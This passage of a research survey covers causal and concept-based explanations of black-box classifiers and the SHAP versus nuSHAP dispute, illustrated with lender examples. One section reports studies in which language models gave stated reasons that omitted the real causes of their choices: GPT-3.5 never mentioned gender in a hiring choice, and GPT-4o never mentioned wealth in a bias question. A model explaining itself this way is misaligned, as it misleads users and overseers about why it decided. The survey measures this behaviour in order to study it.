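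A causal model of the whole situation needs a link from collateral to guarantor. In that model, removing the collateral does not prevent the loan, so collateral fails the simple test. Halpern's definition, however, allows a set $W$ of variables to be held at their actual values. If the guarantor is held at 0, removing the collateral does prevent the loan, so collateral is still an actual cause. The later version of responsibility divides 1 by the total number of variables changed or held in place, so collateral now has a responsibility of 1/2.

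The example has the same structure as a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Her throw is the cause, even though Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Chockler and Halpern translate the puzzle into two coupled pixels, where switching on the first switches off the second, and a classifier that outputs "active" if either is on. Tools that treat the pixels as independent would report the first pixel but not show that the second would have taken its place.

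The first answer, 1, is correct for an auditor who wants to know how the lender's model treats the application form. An applicant who wants to know whether the collateral was worth putting up needs the second model, and querying the lender cannot reveal the friend.

The two papers on images disagree about whether pixels can be treated as causally independent. Chockler and Halpern (2024) write that pixels may well have causal connections, that no existing approach takes these into account, and that good explanations will have to. Chockler and colleagues (2026) describe independence as accurate for images, not just a convenient approximation, because covering one part of a picture changes no other pixel. This is true of the image file that the network receives, so it supports using ReX to study the network. It does not justify conclusions about the scene in the photograph, where removing a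 bus would also remove its shadow. Chockler and colleagues accept that independence may fail for models that base their decisions on learned concepts, and that ReX's results could then be inaccurate.

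## Causal explanations in terms of concepts

The methods in the previous section name pixels or form fields as causes. In a photograph, the same pixels carry a wing's shape, pattern and colour, so naming them may not show which property the network responded to. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, ran LIME and SHAP on a bird classifier, and both highlighted parts of the bird without showing which of these properties mattered. Naming single words as causes has a similar problem. In "the waiter could not have been ruder", no one word expresses bad service, and other reviews make the same complaint in different words.

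A concept is a property that a person can name, such as "has striped wings", "the service was bad" or "the patient's age". Concepts make explanations easier to read and let one explanation cover many inputs, but they are not inputs to the model. An auditor can set the income field on a loan form to 0, but a photograph has no field for striped wings. The auditor must first identify the concepts in an image or text, then either find a way to change them or compare inputs that already differ in those concepts. Concepts also tend to occur together, so the auditor cannot assume they are causally independent.

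### A causal graph from annotations and predictions

Sani and colleagues estimate a causal graph that links concepts in images to a black box's output. Their method uses a set of images, annotations of the concepts in each image, and the class that the black box gives each image. It does not change any inputs or need access to the model itself.

The method uses an existing algorithm called FCI, which starts by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if a statistical test finds the two variables independent, overall or among images that agree on some of the other variables. The pattern of independence then determines the direction of some of the remaining links. The user also tells the algorithm that the model's output cannot cause anything in the image.

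| Link between a concept and the output | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Concept → output | The concept is a cause of the output |
| Concept ↔ output | An unmeasured common cause affects both, and the concept is not a cause |
| Concept ∘→ output | The concept is a cause, or there is an unmeasured common cause, or both |
| No link | The two are independent once some of the other concepts are taken into account |

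Sani and colleagues used a simulation to test whether the algorithm can detect a cause that is missing from the annotations. They generated 5,000 images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and rectangles. A vertical bar or a circle made a positive label more likely, and the other shapes had no effect on it. But horizontal bars were rarer in images with a vertical bar, and rectangles were more common in images with a circle or a horizontal bar. The simulation's formulas imply that 69% of images with a horizontal bar have a positive label, compared with 81% of those without one, although the bar has no effect on the label.

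They trained a neural network on these images and ran FCI on its outputs, leaving circles out of the annotations. FCI classified the vertical bar as a possible cause of the output and linked the rectangle to the output through an unmeasured common cause.

The algorithm can infer this because the horizontal bar is independent of the output among images that agree on the vertical bar. The horizontal bar makes rectangles more likely, so if rectangles affected the output, the horizontal bar would also be associated with the output among these images. Rectangles are therefore not a cause, and their association with the output must come from something nobody annotated, here the circle. The argument assumes that variables are independent because no causal path connects them, not because two effects cancel out.

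The result also depends on having the right annotations. Without the horizontal bar in the table, the algorithm could not have ruled out the rectangle, and would have classed it as a possible cause.

### Birds and X-rays

Sani and colleagues then applied the method to a network that sorted 3,538 bird photographs into nine groups with 87% accuracy on test images. They condensed the dataset's 312 yes/no annotations into 26 concepts. To see how stable the graph was, they ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data and counted how often each concept came out as a cause or possible cause. Wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape did so most often.

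A second network detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with about 75% accuracy. The data were 239 images, with seven findings taken from radiologists' reports. Among the possible causes, the most stable were collapsed lung tissue, infiltration and fluid around the lung, all clinically relevant to pneumonia.

The X-ray result is weaker evidence than it seems. The images without pneumonia all came from reports with no findings, so the seven findings occurred only in pneumonia images. A frequent finding would therefore correlate with the answer "pneumonia" even if the network recognised the disease by some other sign. FCI can sometimes detect such a hidden common cause, but the stability counts included possible causes, where FCI had not ruled out a hidden common cause.

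Sani and colleagues acknowledge having no true graph to check their results against. They suggest testing a graph by making realistic edits to images and seeing whether the output changes. They also describe an informal test of this kind on Google's image-labelling service, which had labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". When someone recoloured the skin light beige, the label changed to "monocular".

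### Learning the factors instead of naming them

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, do without annotations. They train a second model to generate images from a short list of numbers, called latent factors. Some of these factors, $\alpha$, are meant to affect the classifier's output $Y$. The others, $\beta$, account for the remaining variation in the images. Training maximises

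$$I(\alpha; Y) + \lambda D$$

where $D$ measures how closely the generated images resemble the real data, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight this has. The first term is the mutual information between $\alpha$ and $Y$, which measures how much knowing $\alpha$ reduces uncertainty about the output. If $\alpha$ completely determines which of two equally common classes the classifier returns, the mutual information is one bit. If $\alpha$ makes no difference, it is zero.

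The method draws every factor independently at random, so no common cause can affect both a factor and the output. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that in this setting mutual information, which usually measures only association, equals a standard measure of causal influence.

The first test used a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with one factor in $\alpha$ and seven in $\beta$. Changing $\alpha$ opened or closed the loops that distinguish the two digits, and the network's classification changed too. Changing the other factors altered properties such as slant and thickness, but not the classification. The second test used pictures of T-shirts, dresses and coats. Giving a factor in $\alpha$ a random value greatly reduced the classifier's accuracy, while doing the same to a factor in $\beta$ had almost no effect.

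Unlike Sani and colleagues' method, this one can find an influence that no annotator thought of. But the factors have no names, so a person has to decide from the generated images what each one means. Two properties that nearly always occur together may also end up in one factor. The method also needs more access to the classifier, because it uses the class probabilities and their gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect each probability.

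### Rewriting one concept in a text

Language models make it possible to change a named concept directly. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, ask one language model to rewrite a text so that a single concept changes, and then give both versions to the model they want to explain. If $f(x)$ is the explained model's list of class probabilities for text $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten text, the estimated effect is

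$$f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$$

For example, suppose the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". If the classifier's probability of a five-star rating rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the change in service has an effect of 0.5. Averaging this effect over many reviews gives the concept's overall effect.

The user has to supply a causal graph of the concepts. The language model's prompt includes an instruction not to change confounders, which are concepts that influence both the concept under study and the output.

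Rewriting every text can be slow and expensive, so Gat and colleagues also developed a matching method that is up to 1,000 times faster. It searches existing reviews for one that describes the desired kind of service and otherwise resembles the original.

They tested both approaches on restaurant reviews that people had edited to change the food, service, ambiance or noise. The edits covered 24 kinds of change. For five models that predicted star ratings, they compared each estimated effect with the effect of the human edit. The table gives the average error over three distance measures, with either one or ten counterfactual texts per review.

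| Source of the counterfactual text | One text | Ten texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, shown no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gat and colleagues' matching method | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the desired value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting with ChatGPT had roughly half the error of a random match. The small model did best, but it was trained on the same kind of human edits that served as the standard, and few auditors will have such edits for their own data.

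Gat and colleagues also prove that estimates from counterfactual texts rank concepts in the correct order of their causal effects. A method that only analyses existing data can get the order wrong because of an unrecorded common cause. However, the proof assumes that the rewrites produce, on average, the same predictions as texts in which the concept really had been different. It does not show that a particular language model writes such texts.

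### When a rewrite changes too much

A rewrite meant to change one concept in a text can easily change another. Suppose a rating model adds one star when the service in a review changes from bad to good, and half a star for good decor. If the rewrite makes the waiter friendly but omits the original's praise for the decor, the rating rises by only half a star, and the auditor underestimates the effect of service.

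*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) adds a check in which a language model labels the concepts again after each rewrite. The method accepts the new text only if the intended concept has changed and the number of side effects on other concepts is within a limit. It then learns a causal graph from the accepted texts, so it combines rewriting with an approach like that of Sani and colleagues.

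The check only works if the limit on side effects is strict. The paper's worked example, about a papaya, has two concepts (softness and colour) and allows one side effect. When the method changes the softness, only the colour could also change, so the limit would never reject a rewrite. A language model also does both the rewriting and the labelling, so if it misinterprets a concept, it may make the same error in both steps and the check would miss it.

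When a rewrite changes one concept, sometimes a second ought to change with it. If a rewrite changes a job applicant's age from 54 to 26 but leaves "30 years of experience" in place, the text makes no sense. An auditor measuring the total effect of age has to let the experience change too, whereas measuring the direct effect requires holding it fixed. Gat and colleagues' prompts allow for either.

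*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for concept-based explanations, deals with this by generating its texts from a complete causal model of the concepts. When one concept changes, the causal model determines which others change with it, and the benchmark generates a new text from the new values. Comparing the explained model's predictions for the two texts gives a reference effect for scoring explanation methods. With real texts, nobody knows the full causal model, so an auditor has to assume one.

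### Comparing a model's stated reasons with its causes

Language models can also explain their own answers, and concept effects can be used to test these explanations. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time and justified its choices by skills, traits and age. When the applicants' genders were swapped and everything else stayed the same, it chose the applicant now described as a woman 70% of the time, and none of its explanations in either case mentioned gender.

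Matton and colleagues turn this into a general method that needs only the model's responses. A second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question, either removing a concept or replacing its value. The effect of a concept $C$ on the answer $Y$ is the average difference between the answers to the rewritten questions and to the original:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'} \sum_{y} P(y \mid x') \ln\frac{P(y \mid x')}{P(y \mid x)}$$

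Here $x$ is the original question, and the first sum runs over its $n$ rewritten versions $x'$. If the answers do not change, the effect is zero. For the nursing question, the swap raises the share of answers that favour the first applicant from 26% to 70%, which gives an effect of about 0.42.

The second language model also records how often the explanations cite each concept as an influence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the concepts' effects. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects.

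Matton and colleagues tested three models on 30 questions about social bias and 30 about medicine, and collected 50 responses to each version of a question. To reduce noise, they used a statistical model that shares information between similar concepts. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medicine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
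| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, and all three models are now more than two years old. The individual questions are more informative. One question was which of two bake-sale volunteers, a rich man and a low-income man, was generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this was undetermined, but when the question no longer mentioned their wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help with measurements. Wealth had an effect of 0.64, yet its explanations never cited wealth and always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model avoid a choice when a question mentions social identity.

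A model can score high despite a serious omission in its explanations. On the same question, GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, although its explanations mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.28, only 2% of the time. The score stayed high because the explanations always mentioned the tasks, which had the largest effect.

Changing one concept at a time can also miss an influence, just as removing collateral alone does not overturn the lender's approval when there is a guarantor. In one medical question, a patient denies being underweight and refuses hospital meals. Both details suggest an eating disorder, so removing only one might leave the answer unchanged. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

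### Abductive explanations made of concepts

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) consider several concepts at once in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. Their abductive and contrastive explanations follow the usual definitions, except that the features are concepts and the only change allowed is to erase them.

The method needs access to the model's internals, so someone who can only submit images cannot use it. It splits a vision model into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a head, which turns the embedding into a class. It then erases concepts from the embedding and passes the result to the head.

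The method uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, to find a concept in the embedding. It averages CLIP's representations of several captions about a concept such as "harbour" to get a direction in that space. A linear map learned from training images connects the space to the vision model's embeddings.

Erasing one concept can change another. Suppose an embedding has a strength of 1 for "sea" and 0.8 for "harbour", and the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Subtracting the "sea" component reduces "harbour" to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Canizales and colleagues propose a correction that brings "sea" to zero and keeps "harbour" at 0.8. The correction preserves only the concepts on the list. Two older erasure methods they also tested do not use it.

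With 300 concepts, there are too many combinations of erasures to check, so the search assumes that the head is monotone. Here, this means that restoring an erased concept never overturns the original prediction. A single test with all the other concepts erased then shows whether a set is sufficient.

Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by taking abductive explanations they had found and restoring up to ten random concepts, one at a time. Across eight groups of images, the prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks. They say the assumption holds in the great majority of cases, but that hardly fits the 53% figure, which comes from satellite images of rivers that a network mistook for crops. A single failure shows that a set is not an abductive explanation of that image.

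A contrastive explanation requires only one combination of erasures that changes the prediction, so it does not depend on this assumption, as long as the search has checked every smaller set.

The experiments covered five vision models, with 150 to 300 concepts each. For one group of images, the search found more than 10,000 abductive explanations per image on average. To summarise them, Canizales and colleagues looked for a few explanations that together applied to every image in a group, such as all the cars that a network had classified correctly. For each of the four groups in their main results, five or fewer explanations were enough with at least one of the erasure methods. Explanations with one or two concepts usually applied to more images than longer ones.

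### Missing concepts and wrong labels

All the methods that start from a list of named concepts can overlook a concept that is not on it. In Matton and colleagues' tests, a concept that the second language model does not list gets no effect score. Erasure leaves an unlisted concept in the embedding. Suppose a network needs both forest and grass to recognise a deer, but the list includes "forest" but not "grass". Erasing every listed concept except "forest" leaves the grass in place, so the network still recognises the deer and "forest" wrongly appears sufficient.

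Errors in the labels can make a concept look like a cause when it is not. Suppose a network responds only to circles, and half the images contain a circle. Rectangles appear in 80% of images with a circle and 20% of those without, and the circle labels are wrong 10% of the time. Among images labelled as having a circle, the network responds to 97% of those with a rectangle but only 69% of those without. Rectangles still seem to matter after taking the circle labels into account, so an algorithm like FCI could keep a link between rectangles and the output. More images would not remove this link, because the difference comes from the wrong labels rather than chance.

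Concept directions can also be wrong. Canizales and colleagues found that the explanations covering the most images included "fairy" and "coal" for satellite images of crops, and "boat, sausage, wreck and sea" for ships. They treat irrelevant concepts as a sign that a model relies on spurious patterns, but the direction for "fairy" may instead overlap with some unrelated visual property of fields. For VGG19, an older image network whose explanations contained the most irrelevant concepts, they similarly suggest that the linear map to CLIP may be responsible rather than the network itself.

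## Rules and causes compared with feature attribution

Feature attribution explains a decision by scoring each feature's contribution to it. LIME and SHAP, the two best-known methods, can work from queries alone, so an auditor could use either in place of a rule or a causal explanation. Researchers disagree about how to interpret the scores and how misleading they can be.

### LIME: a linear model near the instance

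From its random queries around the instance, LIME fits a linear model $g(\mathbf{x}) = b + \sum_i a_i x_i$ by minimising

$$\sum_{\mathbf{x}} w(\mathbf{x})\,\big[\kappa(\mathbf{x}) - g(\mathbf{x})\big]^2$$

where the weight $w(\mathbf{x})$ is larger for inputs closer to the instance. The coefficients $a_i$ are the explanation.

Suppose we count an approval by the original lender as 1 and a refusal as 0, and use a linear model to explain the approval of (1,1,1). If all eight inputs have equal weights, the coefficients are 0.75 for income and 0.25 each for collateral and guarantor. If each input's weight is instead divided by nine for every feature on which it differs from (1,1,1), the coefficients are 0.99, 0.09 and 0.09. Income then looks 11 times as important as collateral instead of three times, although the lender and the applicant are the same. A linear model also cannot express "or".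 The model with equal weights predicts 0.5 for (1,0,0), an applicant the lender refuses.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used either LIME or SHAP in the same fairness test on synthetic data and found SHAP more stable. SHAP was also faster, but the comparison used versions such as TreeSHAP, which is made for one type of model, so an auditor who can only submit queries may not get the same speed.

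### SHAP: an average over all orders

SHAP uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In SHAP the players are the features. The value of a set $S$ of features is the model's expected output when those features keep the instance's values and the others vary:

$$e(S) = \mathbf{E}\big[\kappa(\mathbf{x}) \mid x_i = v_i \text{ for all } i \in S\big]$$

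With $n$ features, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[e(S \cup \{i\}) - e(S)\big]$$

where the sum runs over all sets that do not contain $i$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. The formula therefore describes a simple procedure: reveal the instance's values one at a time in random order, record how much each one changes the expected output, and average over all orders.

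For the lender's approval of (1,1,1), with coin tosses for the unrevealed features, the expected outputs are:

| Values revealed | Expected output |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.375 |
| Income | 0.75 |
| Collateral, or guarantor, or both | 0.5 |
| Income and at least one of the others | 1 |

Income comes first in a third of the orders and raises the expected output by 0.375. In every other order it raises it by 0.5, from 0.5 to 1. Its score is therefore

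$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.375) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.5) = 0.458$$

Collateral adds 0.125 when it comes first, 0.25 when only income comes before it, and nothing when the guarantor comes before it. Collateral's score is $\tfrac{1}{3}(0.125) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.25) = 0.083$, and the guarantor's is the same. The three scores add up to 0.625, the difference between this applicant's output (1) and the average output (0.375).

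Shapley's formula is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. For example, two features with identical effects on every set get equal scores, and a feature that never changes a set's value gets zero.

The calculation needs the value of every set of features, and 30 features form over a billion sets. The SHAP tool therefore estimates the scores from a sample of queries. In a 2026 conference talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva objects that these estimates come without guarantees. But the main dispute is about the exact scores.

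### The lender's approval, explained three ways

| | Income | Collateral | Guarantor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abductive explanations that contain it | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SHAP score | 0.458 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

All three rank income first and the collateral and guarantor equal, but the SHAP scores do not show that the collateral and guarantor can replace each other. For example, suppose one lender requires both of two features and another accepts either. For an applicant who has both, each lender's two features get equal SHAP scores (0.375 each for the first lender, 0.125 each for the second). The abductive explanations differ in structure, since the first lender has one explanation with both features and the second has two with one feature each.

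SHAP scores also depend on who else applies. Suppose 90% of applicants have an income, 10% have collateral and 10% have a guarantor, and that these features are independent. The scores for the same approval are then 0.073 for income and 0.378 for each of the other two features. Income has dropped from first place to last, although it is still the only feature whose loss alone would overturn the approval. The abductive explanations and the degrees of responsibility are unchanged because they do not use the frequencies.

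Both results are correct. Nearly everyone in this population has an income, so the applicant differs from the average in having collateral and a guarantor.

### A score of zero for the feature that decides

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025), in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, give an example that is harder to defend. The model has two yes/no features and returns a number:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
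| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The instance is (1,1). If $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is. The only abductive explanation is $\{x_1\}$, which is also the only contrastive one, so $x_2$ is irrelevant to this output.

If each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output is 3/4 before anything is revealed, 1 once $x_1$ is known, 5/4 if only $x_2$ is known, and 1 if both are. With two features there are two orders, so the scores are

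$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{5}{4}\right) = 0$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{5}{4} - \tfrac{3}{4}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The feature that fixes the output, $x_1$, gets an attribution of zero, and the irrelevant feature gets all of the attribution. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 1/4, and revealing it second lowers it by the same amount, so the two effects cancel.

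Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, show that the score of the irrelevant feature, $x_2$, can be arbitrarily large. If the outputs for $x_1 = 0$ are $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$, then $x_1$ always scores 0 and $x_2$ scores $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 100$, the outputs are −599 and 201, and $x_2$ scores 100. These outputs, which occur only when $x_1 = 0$, determine the scores for an instance in which $x_1 = 1$.

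The example depends on treating 3/2 and 1 as different outputs. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* states a tolerance of 0.5, under which the two would count as the same. Then $x_2 = 1$ would also be a sufficient explanation, and $x_2$ would be relevant. But the paper's tables treat the outputs as different, and Létoffé and colleagues later remove the problem by requiring exact equality.

### Objections to the examples

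The critique began with classifiers. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva showed that exact Shapley values can be zero for a relevant feature and nonzero for an irrelevant one. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that those early examples could be criticized because such classifiers might be rare and because the calculations treat classes as numbers.

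SHAP scores can depend heavily on how the classes are numbered. Marques-Silva's talk gives an example of a classifier with three features and the classes 0, 1, 4 and 7. For an instance whose first feature alone guarantees class 1, the features' SHAP scores are 0, 0.083 and −0.5. If the last two classes are renumbered 2 and 3, with no other change to the classifier, the scores become 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222, and the first feature goes from ranking last in absolute size to ranking first. This counts against applying SHAP to arbitrary class numbers, but not against applying it to a model whose output is a real quantity, such as a price or a probability.

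The critics therefore turned to models that predict numbers. One could still object that the output in their small tables jumps from one value to another, while many real models change gradually. Létoffé and colleagues answer this objection with a continuous function of two features between 0 and 2, in which a small change to the input can cause only a limited change in the output. At (1,1), the first feature again determines the output by itself but gets an attribution score of 0, while the second gets 0.25.

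In a talk, Marques-Silva counts how often the problems occur across all 65,536 yes/no functions of four yes/no features. Each function has 16 possible instances, for a total of 1,048,576.

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 781,696 |
| An irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one | 61.7% | 105,184 |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 43,008 |
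| Both a nonzero irrelevant feature and a zero relevant one | 4.0% | 5,728 |
| An irrelevant feature has the highest score of all | 1.9% | 1,664 |

Scores are compared by absolute value. The first problem is nearly universal, but the one most likely to mislead a reader, ranking an irrelevant feature first, affects about one instance in 630. These figures weight every possible function equally. Most possible functions look like random tables of answers, and trained models usually don't, so the rates for real models could be higher or lower.

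### What a SHAP score measures

The lender has the first problem in the table. When it refuses (0,1,1), the lack of income guarantees the refusal, so the collateral and the guarantor are irrelevant. Yet each has a SHAP score of 0.042, while income's is −0.458.

The best defence of SHAP is that these small positive scores are correct, because SHAP measures average contribution, not sufficiency. Someone who learns only that an applicant has collateral should think approval more likely, and the score reflects this. Similarly, learning that $x_2$ is 1 in the counterexample raises the expected output from 3/4 to 5/4. On this view, relevance and SHAP scores measure different things, so they need not agree.

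*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), one of the critics' papers, considers this reply. It accepts that the two might be "different and unrelated measures of feature importance", but doubts that any interpretation of the scores would stop them from misleading the people who rely on them. It also points out that the case for using Shapley values included a stronger claim. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who helped introduce them to machine learning, wrote in 2010 that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

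The dispute is about what "no influence" means. Shapley's axiom guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that never changes the expected output, whichever other values are already known. In the counterexample, $x_2$ does not meet this condition because it changes the output whenever $x_1$ is 0, so the axiom holds. In the everyday sense, a feature has no influence if changing it could not have affected this prediction, but the axiom does not guarantee a zero for every such feature.

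The defence also does little to justify the score of $x_1$. Even if the score is meant as an average contribution, a reader who sees a zero will probably conclude that $x_1$ contributed nothing, when it contributed 1/4 in one order and −1/4 in the other.

Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the most significant findings in publications that use SHAP should be reassessed. This would be a huge task, since the original SHAP paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Their argument is strong against studies that took a SHAP score as proof that a feature did or did not matter to a particular decision, but much weaker against studies that used the scores to summarise how a model's output differs from its average.

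*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) had reached a related conclusion before the counterexamples. It argues that the game used to compute the scores does not match how people want to use them, and advises against them except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation. The newer critique had a mixed reception at first. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) discloses that NeurIPS did not accept it and recommends that readers look at the public reviews.

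In *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*, Christoph Molnar, who writes about interpretable machine learning, defends imperfect methods in general. In his experience, which he admits is anecdotal evidence, SHAP and two other kinds of interpretation usually give a fairly coherent picture of a model. Such agreement would make SHAP more credible as a guide to a model's overall behaviour, but a method can describe overall behaviour well and still mislead about one decision.

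### nuSHAP: scoring sufficiency

The critics do not want to abandon Shapley values. They blame the choice of $e(S)$, the expected output, as the value of a set. Their alternative, nuSHAP, keeps Shapley's formula but replaces $e(S)$ with

$$a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the prediction} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A feature's score is then the share of random orders in which revealing it makes the revealed set sufficient for the first time. Since 1954, political scientists have measured a voter's power in the same way, by how often the voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

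In the counterexample, $x_1$ now scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. For the lender's approval of (1,1,1), a set of features is sufficient if it contains income and at least one of the others. When features are added one at a time, income makes the set sufficient in four of the six orders, and collateral and guarantor do so in one each, so the scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For the refusal of (0,1,1), income scores 1 and the others score 0. The scores no longer depend on the frequencies of the features or the names of the classes.

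nuSHAP scores don't reflect how often a feature matters. Suppose a lender uses 21 yes/no features and approves everyone with an income except one applicant, who differs from our approved applicant only in a minor feature, such as whether the form includes a phone number. Income and phone number are both necessary for our applicant's approval, so nuSHAP gives each a score of 1/2. But changing income would alter the decision on all but two of the roughly two million possible applications, while changing the phone number would alter it on only two. SHAP scores reflect this difference, with about 0.50 for income and 0.05 for the phone number.

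To estimate the scores, nuSHAP draws random orders of the features and counts how often each feature completes a sufficient set. In the experiments, Marques-Silva and colleagues used enough orders to keep the error to at most 0.0015 with 98.5% probability. Proving at every step that a set is sufficient would take too long for a complex model, so nuSHAP checks sufficiency against a recorded sample.

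nuSHAP is therefore "guaranteed" not to mislead only in the sense that it never gives a nonzero score to a feature that is irrelevant on the sample. A feature's relevance on the sample can differ from its relevance to the model. In the auditor's first four queries to the lender, income alone looked sufficient for the approval of (1,1,1). From those queries, nuSHAP would give income a score of 1 and the other two features 0, instead of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. If star sign also looked sufficient by chance, as in the earlier example, it would get half of the total score, although the lender ignores it.

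### How far the two rankings agree

Marques-Silva and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, with models ranging from logistic regression to a neural network for handwritten digits (MNIST). They explained 50 instances from each tabular dataset and 20 digit images. Both tools used the same queries, which the researchers recorded while running SHAP.

They measured agreement with rank-biased overlap. It takes the share of features two rankings have in common among their top one, top two and so on up to the top five, and halves the weight at each step. The last column of the table gives the average expected from two random rankings.

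| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | Random rankings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| connect-4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| dna | 180 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.002 |

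The overlap between the two tools is higher than chance would produce on all ten tables, and on iris it is close to the maximum. Marques-Silva and colleagues see "essentially no correlation", which fits MNIST but not the tables. They also find it surprising that the overlap is never 1, but a measure that stops at the fifth place can reach at most 0.97, or 0.94 with only four features. Some instances in iris and mux6 reached that maximum, so the two tools ranked the top features identically for those instances.

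The results for mux6 and corral are the most informative. Each has six yes/no features, so there are 64 possible inputs, and the samples contained almost all of them. The sufficiency checks were therefore nearly exact, and the remaining disagreement cannot come from a poor sample. The MNIST sample had about 2,900 pictures, a tiny share of those possible. Two pixel rankings can also highlight the same part of a digit without sharing any pixels in their top five.

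Ties can also lower the overlap. The lender's collateral and guarantor have equal scores under both methods, so two correct rankings can list them in different orders. The overlap also depends on how SHAP scores are ranked. On the dna dataset, ranking them by absolute size, so that large negative scores count as important, raises the mean overlap from 0.17 to 0.43.

Low overlap means that a user's choice of tool can change which features seem to matter. It is evidence that SHAP is wrong only if one already accepts sufficiency as the standard. nuSHAP was slower than SHAP on the smallest datasets (1.5 seconds on iris, where SHAP took almost no time) and faster on the largest (49 seconds against 281 on MNIST).

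### A benchmark with known answers

Researchers can compute the right answer for Boolean formulae, which combine yes/no variables with "and", "or" and "not", and score explanation tools against it. *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae* (Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly, 2025) builds on an earlier benchmark that counted a variable as relevant only if it was decisive for its part of the formula. Under that rule, neither the collateral nor the guarantor would count as relevant when an applicant has both. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues argue that both matter, and use the degree of responsibility as the right answer instead.

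They give a fast, two-pass method for computing responsibility in formulae where each variable appears once. For the lender's $x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$ at (1,1,1), the first pass counts two changes to make the "or" part false but only one, to income, to make the whole formula false. The second pass starts from the whole formula and counts how many other changes each variable needs before it becomes decisive, which gives the responsibilities in the table above. For other formulae, they tried every combination of values.

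They generated ten random formulae for each number of variables from three to ten. The monotone ones used only "and" and "or", while the others could also use "not" and "exclusive or" (true if exactly one of its two parts is true). For each formula they trained a neural network to 100% accuracy. Each network had 12 inputs, so at least two inputs had no effect on the correct answer. The tests covered all 4,096 combinations of input values.

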